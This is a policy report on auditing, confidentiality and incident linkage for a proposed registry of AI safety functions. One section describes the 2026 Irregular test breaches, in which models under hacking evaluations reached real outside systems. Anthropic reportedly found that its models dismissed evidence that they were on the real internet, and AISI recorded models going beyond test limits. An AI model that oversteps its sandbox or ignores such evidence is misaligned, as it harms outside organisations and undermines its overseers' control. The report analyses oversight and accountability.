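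Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the plants they visited reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor.

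AI audits would be harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, because two competent auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. A version of the Gujarat system could still work for AI. Illinois is already set to charge large developers a share of the cost of running the Act. With a change in the law, it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

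The state would then have to judge who was competent to audit a frontier developer, and it might have few candidates. MultiState says the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. A cheaper option would be to let developers choose their auditors but require them to switch every three years and publish the fee. Each new auditor would have less future income to protect, although it would need time to learn how the developer worked.

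### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

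The audited companies do not register under this law. The auditors pay an annual fee, which they will probably pass on to their clients. The fee can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

The register will publish each auditor's name, contact details, registration number and certifications, along with the California laws it audits against. It will also include a description of up to 500 words and the auditor's standard procedure, with trade secrets removed. Auditors do not have to pass an examination, and the website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

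The register doesn't have to list clients or results, since the audit report goes to the company that bought it. The bank could look up an auditor that its software supplier had named, but it couldn't look up the supplier to find its auditor. A registry of safety functions could link suppliers to their auditors if each audit entry included the auditor's registration number.

The auditor's report must describe any gaps in evidence or access. This is useful because a finding of no faults means much less if the auditor never saw the filter's logs.

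California's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate systems that they helped to design or operate. They may not seek a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the same work at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not, so an auditor may apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

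The ban on auditing one's own work could shrink an already small pool of auditors. An evaluator that had run a developer's tests for dangerous abilities might be unable to audit whether the developer had tested its models properly. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules more easily, by following their own profession's standards. But many accountants know little about testing AI models and would probably have to hire people with that expertise.

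AB 1405 lets auditors accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit, so auditors still have a reason to please companies that might rehire them. But it also lets the public report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors that break the rules.

### The White House Accord

A third arrangement relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

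The news site PYMNTS reports that the Accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Under the Accord, a registry could record that a company had hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found unless the company chose to share it. In Illinois, by contrast, a customer will be able to read at least a redacted report.

The audits may also differ widely. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing. One company could hire a team to attack its models for three months, another could pay for a two-week review of its documents, and both could truthfully report an external audit. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, though Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns.

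The Accord has two advantages over the Illinois law. First, it starts sooner. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Second, the auditor is to assess whether the controls work properly, which is a better test than whether a company followed its own framework.

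The accord covers little of the supply chain. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, so two of the largest cloud providers have made no promise under it.

Congress could replace these arrangements. Crowell & Moring describe a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent third-party evaluation, but by late November no federal audit requirement had become law. If one does, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state Act, provided its audit requirements are at least as strict.

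### Compliance with two mandatory schemes

Evidence from other fields suggests that legally requiring disclosure is not enough to produce complete records. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

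For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

The share of employers that broke the law may be lower than 95%. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers make that decision themselves, and the city has no list of those that use the tools, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share of the covered employers had complied.

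The New York State Comptroller followed up in December 2025 with an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps because job applicants rarely know what software an employer uses. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those might turn out to be lawful, but the gap suggests the department's checks were not very thorough.

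ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, gives researchers much better data. Federal law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to report their results there within a year of finishing the main measurements. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors reported results for 1,722 (41%) on time and for 2,686 (64%) by the end of the study. Regulators could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

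In August 2022, the health department's inspector general published a smaller check of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported results on time for 35 trials and late for 12, and had not reported results for the other 25. The two samples differ, so the rise from 41% to 49% on time doesn't show that compliance improved. Enforcement had barely begun by then. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed reporting rules took effect.

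Researchers could calculate these rates because sponsors have to register a trial around the time it starts, long before the results are due, which makes missing results easy to spot. An AI registry could likewise list each covered product at launch, with a deadline for the firms to file evidence for each safety function. DeVito's group at Oxford also runs a website that automatically names sponsors whose trial results are overdue. A similar page for AI products would cost little to run, and the bank could check it before renewing its contract with the software company.

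## Protecting confidential information

If the bank can look up its supplier's entries before renewing a contract, scammers and the supplier's competitors can look them up too. A registry's designers must therefore decide who may read each field and how soon.

### What publication could damage

The evidence field is the main threat to trade secrets. A test report on a filter might explain how the software scores a message, and a rival could copy the method. The function's name reveals almost nothing, since everybody knows chatbots have filters.

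Evidence and test results can also help attackers. If a report showed that the filter missed 20 of 100 scam messages, most of them in Welsh, a scammer would know to write in Welsh. The version field adds to the risk because someone who found a flaw in version 5.1 of a model could search the registry for every product that runs on it.

The performer and payer fields reveal who does business with whom. A cloud provider could use them to list the banks that buy filtering from a competitor, then offer each one a discount. Prices are even more sensitive. In the earlier example, the bank paid $50,000 a year for a filter that cost its provider $30,000 to run. Keeping both numbers secret protects the provider, but it also denies the bank information it could use to negotiate a lower price.

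Sharing cost data between competitors can hurt customers. Imagine that the provider planned to offer the filter to a second bank for $38,000, then learned from the registry that its only rival spends $45,000 to run a similar one. It could raise its price to $44,000 and still win the contract, so the bank would pay $6,000 more even though the two providers never spoke.

Firms that exchange current costs or prices can break competition law in the United States and the EU even if they never agree on what to charge. A legal duty to file would probably protect them from that accusation, but the second bank still wouldn't recover its $6,000.

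### When nobody performs a function

If the bank's public entry listed "none" under who filters scams in its phone app, a scammer could search the registry for "none" and have a list of targets within minutes.

The scammer could also open the app and try ten scam requests. Secrecy gives the bank very little protection when anyone can test a safeguard this easily. It matters more for safeguards that outsiders can't easily test, such as monitoring for employees copying a model's weights or reviewing suspicious conversations at weekends.

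Some gaps are of no use to an attacker. If nobody tests the chatbot's answers about loans, borrowers would benefit from knowing, and it is hard to see how a criminal would use that information. A reasonable rule is to publish "none" for functions that guard against mistakes and to withhold it temporarily for functions that guard against deliberate attack.

For a sensitive function, the registry would have to withhold the performer for every bank, including those that have one. If it named a performer for eight banks and marked the other two "withheld," readers would guess that those two had none.

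### Different readers for different fields

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme that gives different readers different information. Only government would receive details of how a developer trains and deploys its models. Test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. In the paper's cybersecurity example, only officials would see the list of cloud providers and data centres used for training, but officials, independent experts and other developers would all see the results of attempts to break in.

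Developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join. Government would get the companies' names, but the copies sent to experts and competitors could leave them out. According to the paper, readers might still recognise a company from the tests described. Each developer could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith, to reassure those who feared that their competitors would stay out.

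The groups overlap. A training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is a safeguard, but it may also be a trade secret, and the paper doesn't settle who should see it. The paper also warns that if developers must disclose their test results, some may run less rigorous tests. It takes developers' worries seriously, which is unsurprising because two of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the lead author did his work on the paper there.

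California and New York have since adopted parts of the proposal.

| Proposal | Position under the two state laws |
|---|---|
| Report incidents to government | Required, but mostly for incidents that cause serious harm, while the proposal also covered near misses |
| Report risk assessments | Large developers publish summaries for new models and send the state confidential ones about internal use |
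| Describe safeguards and risk management | Large developers publish a safety framework |
| Penalise misreporting | Both states can seek penalties from large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Tell government about current and planned training runs | Not required |
| Share confidential reports with other developers and independent experts | Not required |
| Protect developers from liability for what they report | No such protection |

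The states went further than the proposal on safeguards, because anyone can read the published frameworks. They did not adopt the exchange between developers, so neither law requires a company that finds a new way to attack models to warn its competitors.

A registry of safety functions could apply the same idea to each field. The table gives one possible set of defaults, with an extra row for the cost figures discussed earlier.

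| Field | Main risk if published | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Very little | Public |
| Product and version | Attackers find every product with a known flaw | Product public, exact version for customers and the regulator |
| Performer | Business partners and exploitable gaps | Public, except for functions that guard against attack |
| Accountable party | Contract terms | Name public, contract term restricted |
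| Payer | Business partners | Public for payments to evaluators, otherwise restricted |
| Evidence | Trade secrets and weak points | Type and date public, document restricted |
| Dates | Very little, unless they show that the work has lapsed | Public |
| Link to outcomes | Weak points | Public after a delay |
| Cost | Profit margins and competitors' pricing | Restricted, with totals published where safe |

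### Redaction in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact documents it must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Section 1421 of New York's law, as the New York State Senate publishes it, has almost the same wording.

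An earlier version of the New York bill, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees or customers. The final text doesn't list privacy as a reason for redaction, although a developer could still cite a privacy law.

In both states the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and the redaction clause doesn't require it to send the full text to the state. Only the Attorney General can sue over a document that doesn't comply. A customer who suspects a developer has removed an embarrassing test result can complain, but can't use either Act to force the developer to restore it. Illinois will have a better check from 2028, when outside auditors can read the unredacted versions.

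A registry could make redactions narrower. A firm would hide a single field, choose a reason from a fixed list and give an end date. For example, the public entry might read "performer withheld, cybersecurity, until 1 March". The registry would hold the full entry, so its staff could check the reason against the hidden text.

### Filings that the public never sees

California exempts whistleblower reports, incident reports and assessments of internal use from public-records disclosure. The Legislature explained in the bill that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention trade secrets in that explanation, though they are the first listed ground for redaction.

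California is a little stricter than New York about who in government can read the files. It limits access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", while New York limits it to staff "authorized to know". California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing an incident report to another part of government, but New York's office "may consider" them, according to the New York State Senate. New York can also pass on the summaries about internal use, and anything it shares stays exempt from the state's public-records law.

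In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This may make sharing easier, and developers might have fewer separate requests to answer, but each additional recipient adds another place where a report could leak.

New York's exemption doesn't name the disclosure statements that large developers file to register. If someone requested a developer's ownership details, the state could therefore withhold them only under the general exceptions in its public-records law, such as the one for trade secrets. The same would apply to answers about who tests each model, if DIGIT added that question. It would be wise to settle how far those answers are protected before asking for them.

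### Delayed release

Some information is dangerous only for a short time. Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A registry could withhold the entry about the bank's missing scam filter for the same period, then publish it whether or not the bank had added one. The deadline would give the bank a good reason to add the filter quickly.

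Delaying publication protects trade secrets less well, because they can stay valuable for years. Researchers studying how firms react to the EU's December 2027 rules could wait until 2030 for the cost data, by which time it would be of fairly little use to competitors, but a bank that has to choose a supplier this month could not wait.

### When a total gives away its parts

Publishing only totals can still reveal what a firm spends when few firms file. Suppose firms A, B and C spend $30,000, $50,000 and $20,000 on filtering, and the registry publishes the total of $100,000. Firm A can subtract its own $30,000 and learn that B and C together spend $70,000. If only A and B had filed, the total would be $80,000, and A would know that B spends $50,000.

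Changes in the total over time leak information too. If C stopped filing and the total fell from $100,000 to $80,000 while the others spent the same, anyone could work out that C had spent $20,000.

Having more filers does little to protect confidentiality if one of them is far larger than the rest. Suppose ten firms spend a total of $100 million, of which the largest spends $90 million and the second-largest $4 million. The second-largest can subtract its own spending from the published total to learn that the largest spends at most $96 million, which is within 7% of the true figure. Statistics offices often withhold a total when one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure this closely.

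A registry that hides a confidential figure also has to check that readers can't work it out from the rest of the table. If it published $70 million for model providers, $20 million for application developers and $100 million overall, readers could subtract to find the hidden $10 million for cloud providers, the only other group. The registry would have to hide a second figure as well.

American competition authorities set a rough standard for sharing confidential data in their 1996 health care guidelines. They said they would not normally challenge exchanges of price and cost data if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and each published statistic drew on at least five providers, none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The authorities withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so following them no longer gives that assurance, but they are still a useful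 starting point.

By that standard, a registry could publish totals for banks but not for the three companies whose models run nearly all the products in the AI agent index. Those companies' costs may be the most interesting in the supply chain, and they are the hardest to hide in a total. California's anonymised incident report, due from 2027, has the same weakness, because so few companies train frontier models that a few details about an incident could identify one.

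### Adding up figures that nobody can read

Firms may not trust the registry's staff with their costs. Secret sharing, one of several ways to compute on scrambled or encrypted data, lets each firm contribute to a total without showing anyone its figure.

Suppose the registry and a university each run a computer. Firm A splits its figure of 30 (in thousands of dollars) into 1,000 and −970, and sends one piece to each computer. Firm B splits its 50 into −400 and 450, and firm C splits its 20 into 700 and −680. The registry's pieces add up to 1,300 and the university's to −1,200. Together these make 100, the correct total, though neither computer ever held a firm's real figure. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a single piece reveals nothing. Employers in the Boston area have used a similar method to measure the pay gap between men and women without handing over their payrolls.

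The method protects the figures from the registry's staff and from anyone who breaks into one of the computers. A can still subtract its own spending from the total and work out that B and C spend 70 between them. The method also makes false reports harder to catch, because nobody can compare the provider's figure with the bank's invoice. If the registry already holds the entries so that it can check them, encryption adds expense for little benefit.

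### How drug suppliers keep their secrets

A drug maker may buy its active ingredient from a supplier that won't reveal how the ingredient is made. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still needs this information, so the supplier can send it to the agency in a drug master file. The drug maker can then cite the file in its application without reading it.

Under the federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the supplier must authorise each customer in writing and list all authorised customers in the file. The customer includes the letter of authorisation in its application. The FDA ordinarily reads the file only as part of an application that refers to it, and it never approves or rejects the file itself. According to FDA's *Drug Master Files* (1989), reviewers who find a fault send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only the general subject. The supplier must notify its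 customers in writing when it changes the file, preferably well in advance.

The wording of the letter can affect whether the FDA approves a drug. *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026) gives the example of a supplier that adds a second factory, which the FDA has never inspected, to its file. One customer uses only the first factory, but its letter covers the whole file, so the FDA assumes that the customer uses both and declines to approve its drug. The supplier solves the problem with a new letter that names the first factory.

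Suppose the software company that sold the bank its chatbot relies on the model provider to monitor for misuse. The provider would file its detection rules and logs with the registry and get a file number. It would then write a letter allowing the software company to cite the monitoring of model 5.1. The software company's entry would name the provider as the performer and give the file number as evidence.

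The registry's staff would open the file when they checked that entry. If they found that the monitoring stopped at weekends, they would tell the provider exactly that, but tell the software company only that there was a problem with misuse monitoring. The software company could then press the provider for a fix or add its own monitoring. Because the letter named version 5.1, a problem with an untested version 6.0 in the same file wouldn't delay the entry.

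### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The FDA has to approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, so the agency has a reason to read a supplier's file and the supplier has a reason to submit one, even though no law requires the supplier to do so. American companies need no such approval for a chatbot, so a model provider could ignore the registry, and any files submitted might go unread. The arrangement would work better where someone already decides whether a product can go ahead, such as a city government buying chatbots.

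Models also change faster than drug ingredients. A provider can replace a hosted model overnight, whereas a drug maker can test each delivery of an ingredient in a laboratory, and the batch doesn't change afterward. The provider might also have 10,000 customers who each need a letter and a notice of every change, so the registry would have to automate both.

The most serious difference is how much the customer needs to know. A drug maker can often manage without the supplier's recipe if the ingredient passes its tests. But if a model invents figures in long conversations, a bank needs to be told that specifically, because a general warning about accuracy wouldn't help it decide how its chatbot should handle mortgages. An AI version would therefore need a section on known faults and limits that every authorised customer could read, with only the methods kept confidential.

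Suppliers would also gain some power over their customers. The FDA publishes a template, *Withdrawal of Letter of Authorization*, for suppliers that want to revoke a customer's permission to cite their file. During a dispute over fees, a model provider that could do the same might threaten to withdraw evidence that a small software company relies on. The registry could let existing products keep citing the file for six months while the customer looked for another supplier.

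A recent FDA change is worth copying. The agency's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* links to draft guidance on reviewing certain files before the agency receives the generic-drug applications that rely on them. If hundreds of products ran on one model, the registry's staff could likewise review the model's file once, in advance, and then check only how each product used the model.

### The case for publishing more

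Firms can claim confidentiality with almost no effort or expense, so they are likely to claim too much. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained information they called confidential. Many of those claims may have been justified, since a notice about a new chemical describes something that competitors would like to copy. But when nearly every filer makes a claim, the agency receiving them can't easily tell which ones matter.

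Congress tightened the rules for confidentiality claims about chemicals in 2016. Most claims now expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, and the Environmental Protection Agency must review most claims to hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. An AI registry could do the same with a shorter limit, perhaps two years, because the details of a safety filter are rarely worth hiding for ten years.

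Secrecy also removes much of the reward for doing safety work. If one software company runs a scam filter and another has none, but both entries read "withheld, cybersecurity", a bank choosing between them can't tell which has the filter. The company that spent $50,000 on its filter gets no credit, and the one that spent nothing may win the contract by charging less. Letting prospective customers read the restricted entry under a confidentiality agreement would fix most of this. A scammer might pose as a customer, but would have to sign the agreement under a real company's name, and could learn the same information by sending the chatbot ten messages.

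Researchers need individual entries as well as totals. If customers do less safety work when their provider does more, as in Tsoy's model, the total may not change. A registry that published only that total would hide the reaction it was built to detect. Separate totals for providers and customers would reveal it, but there may be too few providers for the registry to publish their total without exposing confidential information about individual ones.

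American statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse confidential business records in secure centres, where staff check the results before releasing them. A registry could let researchers analyse linked entries from banks and model providers on the same terms, and publish the findings without the firms' names or costs.

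## Connecting entries to incidents and other outcomes

Researchers who analyse linked entries in a secure centre could see which firms do the safety work. To learn whether that work prevents harm, they would also need records of incidents and a reliable way to match each one to the right entries.

### What an incident record needs

Suppose the bank's chatbot helps a customer write a convincing scam message on 14 September. The incident record needs the version numbers of the chatbot (3.2) and its model (5.1) so that readers can find the entries for that product in the registry.

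The record should also include the state of each safety function on that day. In the invented entries, the cloud provider and the bank were both filtering replies about scams by September. But the provider may have turned its filter off for two hours of maintenance that afternoon, and the dates field wouldn't show such a short gap. The registry could ask each performer for its log from the day of the incident.

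Readers can judge an incident better if they know how much the system is used. One scam message in 400,000 replies a month is a much better record than one in 4,000.

Finally, someone has to find out which function failed, and whether nobody performed it, it had stopped running, or it ran but missed the message. This can be hard because, as Neumann and Singh note, a product's safeguards can change one another's effects. The form should therefore accept more than one failed function, as well as "undetermined".

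### The test breaches of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. All four companies used Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests AI models for security risks. The tests were meant to run inside a simulated network, but the test environment was connected to the internet.

The public learned of this in stages. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google in mid-September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, while one badly configured environment is a story about managing a supplier. (OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but that was a separate incident.)

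A Meta spokesperson blamed the model's internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's supplier (Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The table lists what the companies' statements reveal about each job.

| Question | What the companies have said | What is not public |
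|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests? | Irregular ran OpenAI's. Anthropic wrote the instructions for its models, and Irregular built the environment | How Anthropic and Irregular divided the work during each run |
| Who had to keep the tests off the internet? | Meta blames Irregular's configuration. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding | The contract terms, and whose job it was to check the connection |
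| Who had to monitor the tests? | Anthropic says both firms could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly | Whether any contract assigned live monitoring |
| Who paid? | Irregular calls the laboratories its customers | The fees, and whether they covered isolation or monitoring |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but not which firm made the mistake. It also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. An open connection is therefore a fault only if either firm had not agreed to it or prepared for it.

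Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is more open about shared failings. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is generous, but it doesn't establish which firm had agreed to do the checking.

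The word "customers" suggests the laboratories paid Irregular, so a registry could provisionally list them as the payers, but it would have to leave the amounts blank. It is also unclear from the statements who will pay for the affected organisations' repairs.

### How long the breaches went unnoticed

Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed them at the time, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach.

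The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, caught a different problem much faster. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI started a test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI recorded 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

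In AISI's case, it is clear who was monitoring the test and that the monitoring worked. AISI's three days is far better than Irregular's three months, although the comparison is a little unfair to Irregular, because large data transfers are easier to notice than a few unusual steps late in a long exercise. Irregular also says that the problem affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that logs from hacking tests look suspicious even when the test is going to plan.

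### What an earlier entry would have settled

If Irregular and each laboratory had filed an entry for "keeping the test environment off the internet" before testing began, they would have had to name the firm doing this and the firm accountable for it, and say whether the environment was supposed to have a connection. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so a different answer from Irregular would have exposed the misunderstanding.

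But if neither firm knew about the open connection, both could have written "isolated" in good faith. The evidence field would have been more useful. Before each test, someone could try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and file the dated result. This check would take a few minutes and would probably have revealed the problem.

In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Irregular normally checks for this, but it says the site was not widely known and its initial review missed it. Someone may also register a name after it has been checked. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run, and a registry entry should give the date of the latest check.

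The entries might not have sped up the warnings between firms by much, because Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July and Irregular told OpenAI about an incident on 29 July. Outsiders would have gained more, because if all four laboratories' entries had listed the same supplier, a reader of Anthropic's disclosure could have asked the other three about it the same day instead of waiting up to seven weeks.

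Version numbers would have been a problem because companies often test models before naming them publicly. Anthropic identified two of its first three models as Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but called the third only an internal research model. OpenAI didn't name the models that Irregular tested. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A registry would have to issue numbers for unreleased models too, and could keep those numbers confidential until release.

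The firms may now produce much of this information anyway. Irregular, for example, plans to agree with its customers on the setup and assumptions of each test and to document them. OpenAI is reviewing how it sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. A registry could ask for a few fields from these documents instead of requiring a new form.

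### One issue or nine incidents

Irregular says the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". *The Record's Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who disagrees: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

The laboratories' own counts add up to nine incidents: four for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's four involved seven test runs. Fewer than nine organisations may have been affected, because Irregular says models from several customers targeted the same website. Irregular also says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one.

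A registry could avoid this argument by giving the underlying fault one ID number and linking a separate record to it for each run, model and affected organisation. Researchers could then count one fault when studying Irregular's controls and count the affected organisations when studying harm.

The finding on what failed may also need to change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after a longer investigation, it said that its models tended to dismiss considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, which it called a form of misalignment. Google says that its model stopped in all three of its cases, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. So the isolation failed for all four laboratories, but each developer's training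 of its model also affected how far the breach went. A record that listed only Irregular's misconfiguration would omit training as a second safeguard.

These findings come from companies investigating themselves. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to transcripts and employees. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, so registry operators should not expect a reliable finding within days.

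### Three days or fifteen

From January 2027, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. According to National Law Review, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. California allows 15 days from discovery (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

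Both states require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, this report goes to an authority such as the police, and Infobae notes that the developer must still send the 72-hour report. The public will also be able to report suspected incidents to New York's AI office.

The Irregular breaches probably fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition broadly covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The companies reported no injuries, and Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done. The Record found no public statement from Irregular or its customers about whether anyone had notified regulators.

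The dates still show what a report could have contained under each deadline. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so a 72-hour report would have been due on 27 July, the day it notified Irregular. That report could have described the incidents but included little about their cause. A 15-day report would have been due on 8 August, by which time OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own cases and the common supplier was known. Neither report could have included the fourth incident, which Anthropic found later in August, or Anthropic's revised view of its models' behaviour.

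New York's shorter deadline is better for warning others, but California's gives a developer more time to get the facts right. New York partly makes up for this by accepting amended reports. A registry could accept the early report as it stands and ask for a finding on the failed function after about 90 days.

Both laws place the duty to report on developers, not on testing firms or other suppliers. A supplier that discovers a problem and doesn't tell the developer can therefore delay the report. Google's incidents took place in May, but Google says it heard about them from Irregular in late July.

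### What incident databases record about suppliers

The AI Incident Database has fields for the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. None of these fits Irregular, which neither developed the models nor deployed them in the ordinary sense. A reader would have to find its role in the description or the linked news reports.

The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise incidents from the news. Two of its summaries appear to describe the same Meta breach. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) names Irregular and says the model altered another company's systems. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) doesn't name Irregular and says no damage occurred. A third summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), mentions misconfigured test environments without saying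 who built them. Searching the three summaries for Irregular would therefore return only one, and treating each Meta entry as a separate incident would probably count the same breach twice.

METR's (2026) chart of incidents grades how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. The two grades are useful for comparing how models behave, but they don't show which company should have stopped the agent.

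These databases could add a field for the failed safety function and another for the firm performing it, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. If the function had a registry number, the entry could include that too.

### Why incident counts mislead

A firm that looks harder for incidents will usually find more. Suppose one bank's chatbot causes 10 incidents a year and the bank notices 8, while another bank's causes 20 and the bank notices 4. The first bank reports twice as many incidents although its chatbot causes half as many.

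The number of incidents a laboratory reports depends partly on how thoroughly it searches, and one that never searched could report zero. Anthropic reported three incidents after scanning 141,006 test runs. While assembling material for METR, it came across transcripts that the first scan had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

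Counts can also make a good safeguard look harmful, because firms tend to add safeguards to their riskiest products. In the invented figures below, a second filter halves the number of incidents for each type of product.

| Type of product | With a second filter | Without a second filter |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, such as loan advice | 36 incidents in 180 products | 8 incidents in 20 products |
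| Low-risk, such as branch opening hours | 1 incident in 20 products | 18 incidents in 180 products |
| All products | 37 incidents in 200 products | 26 incidents in 200 products |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the second filter caused incidents. Comparing products of similar risk corrects this mistake if the registry records what makes a product risky, but its forms won't have a field for everything. For example, a bank may add a filter because its staff have a bad feeling about a new chatbot.

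### Why one year of incidents settles little

Even with perfect reporting and comparable products, serious incidents may be too rare to show whether a safeguard works. Suppose two groups of chatbots handle the same number of conversations, with an expected 10 incidents a year in the group without a second filter and 5 in the group with one.

If incidents happen independently, the variance of each group's yearly count (a measure of how much it varies by chance) equals its expected value. The difference between the two counts then has a variance of 10 + 5 = 15 and a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9, so the expected difference of 5 is only about 1.3 standard deviations. In a given year, the group with the second filter has roughly a 12% chance of having at least as many incidents as the group without it.

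A conventional test calls a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. After t years, the expected difference is 5t and the standard deviation is √(15t), so:

5t = 2.8 × √(15t)

t = 2.8² × 15 / 5² ≈ 4.7 years

Researchers would therefore need nearly five years of data to reliably detect that a filter halves the number of incidents. Both products would probably have changed many times by then. If the expected rates in the groups were only 1 and 0.5 incidents a year, the same test would take about 47 years.

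The calculation may also be too optimistic, because incidents can cluster. The nine Irregular breaches, for example, were not independent. If every underlying fault caused three incidents, the variance would triple and the test would take about 14 years instead of five.

### Near misses, tests and staggered rules

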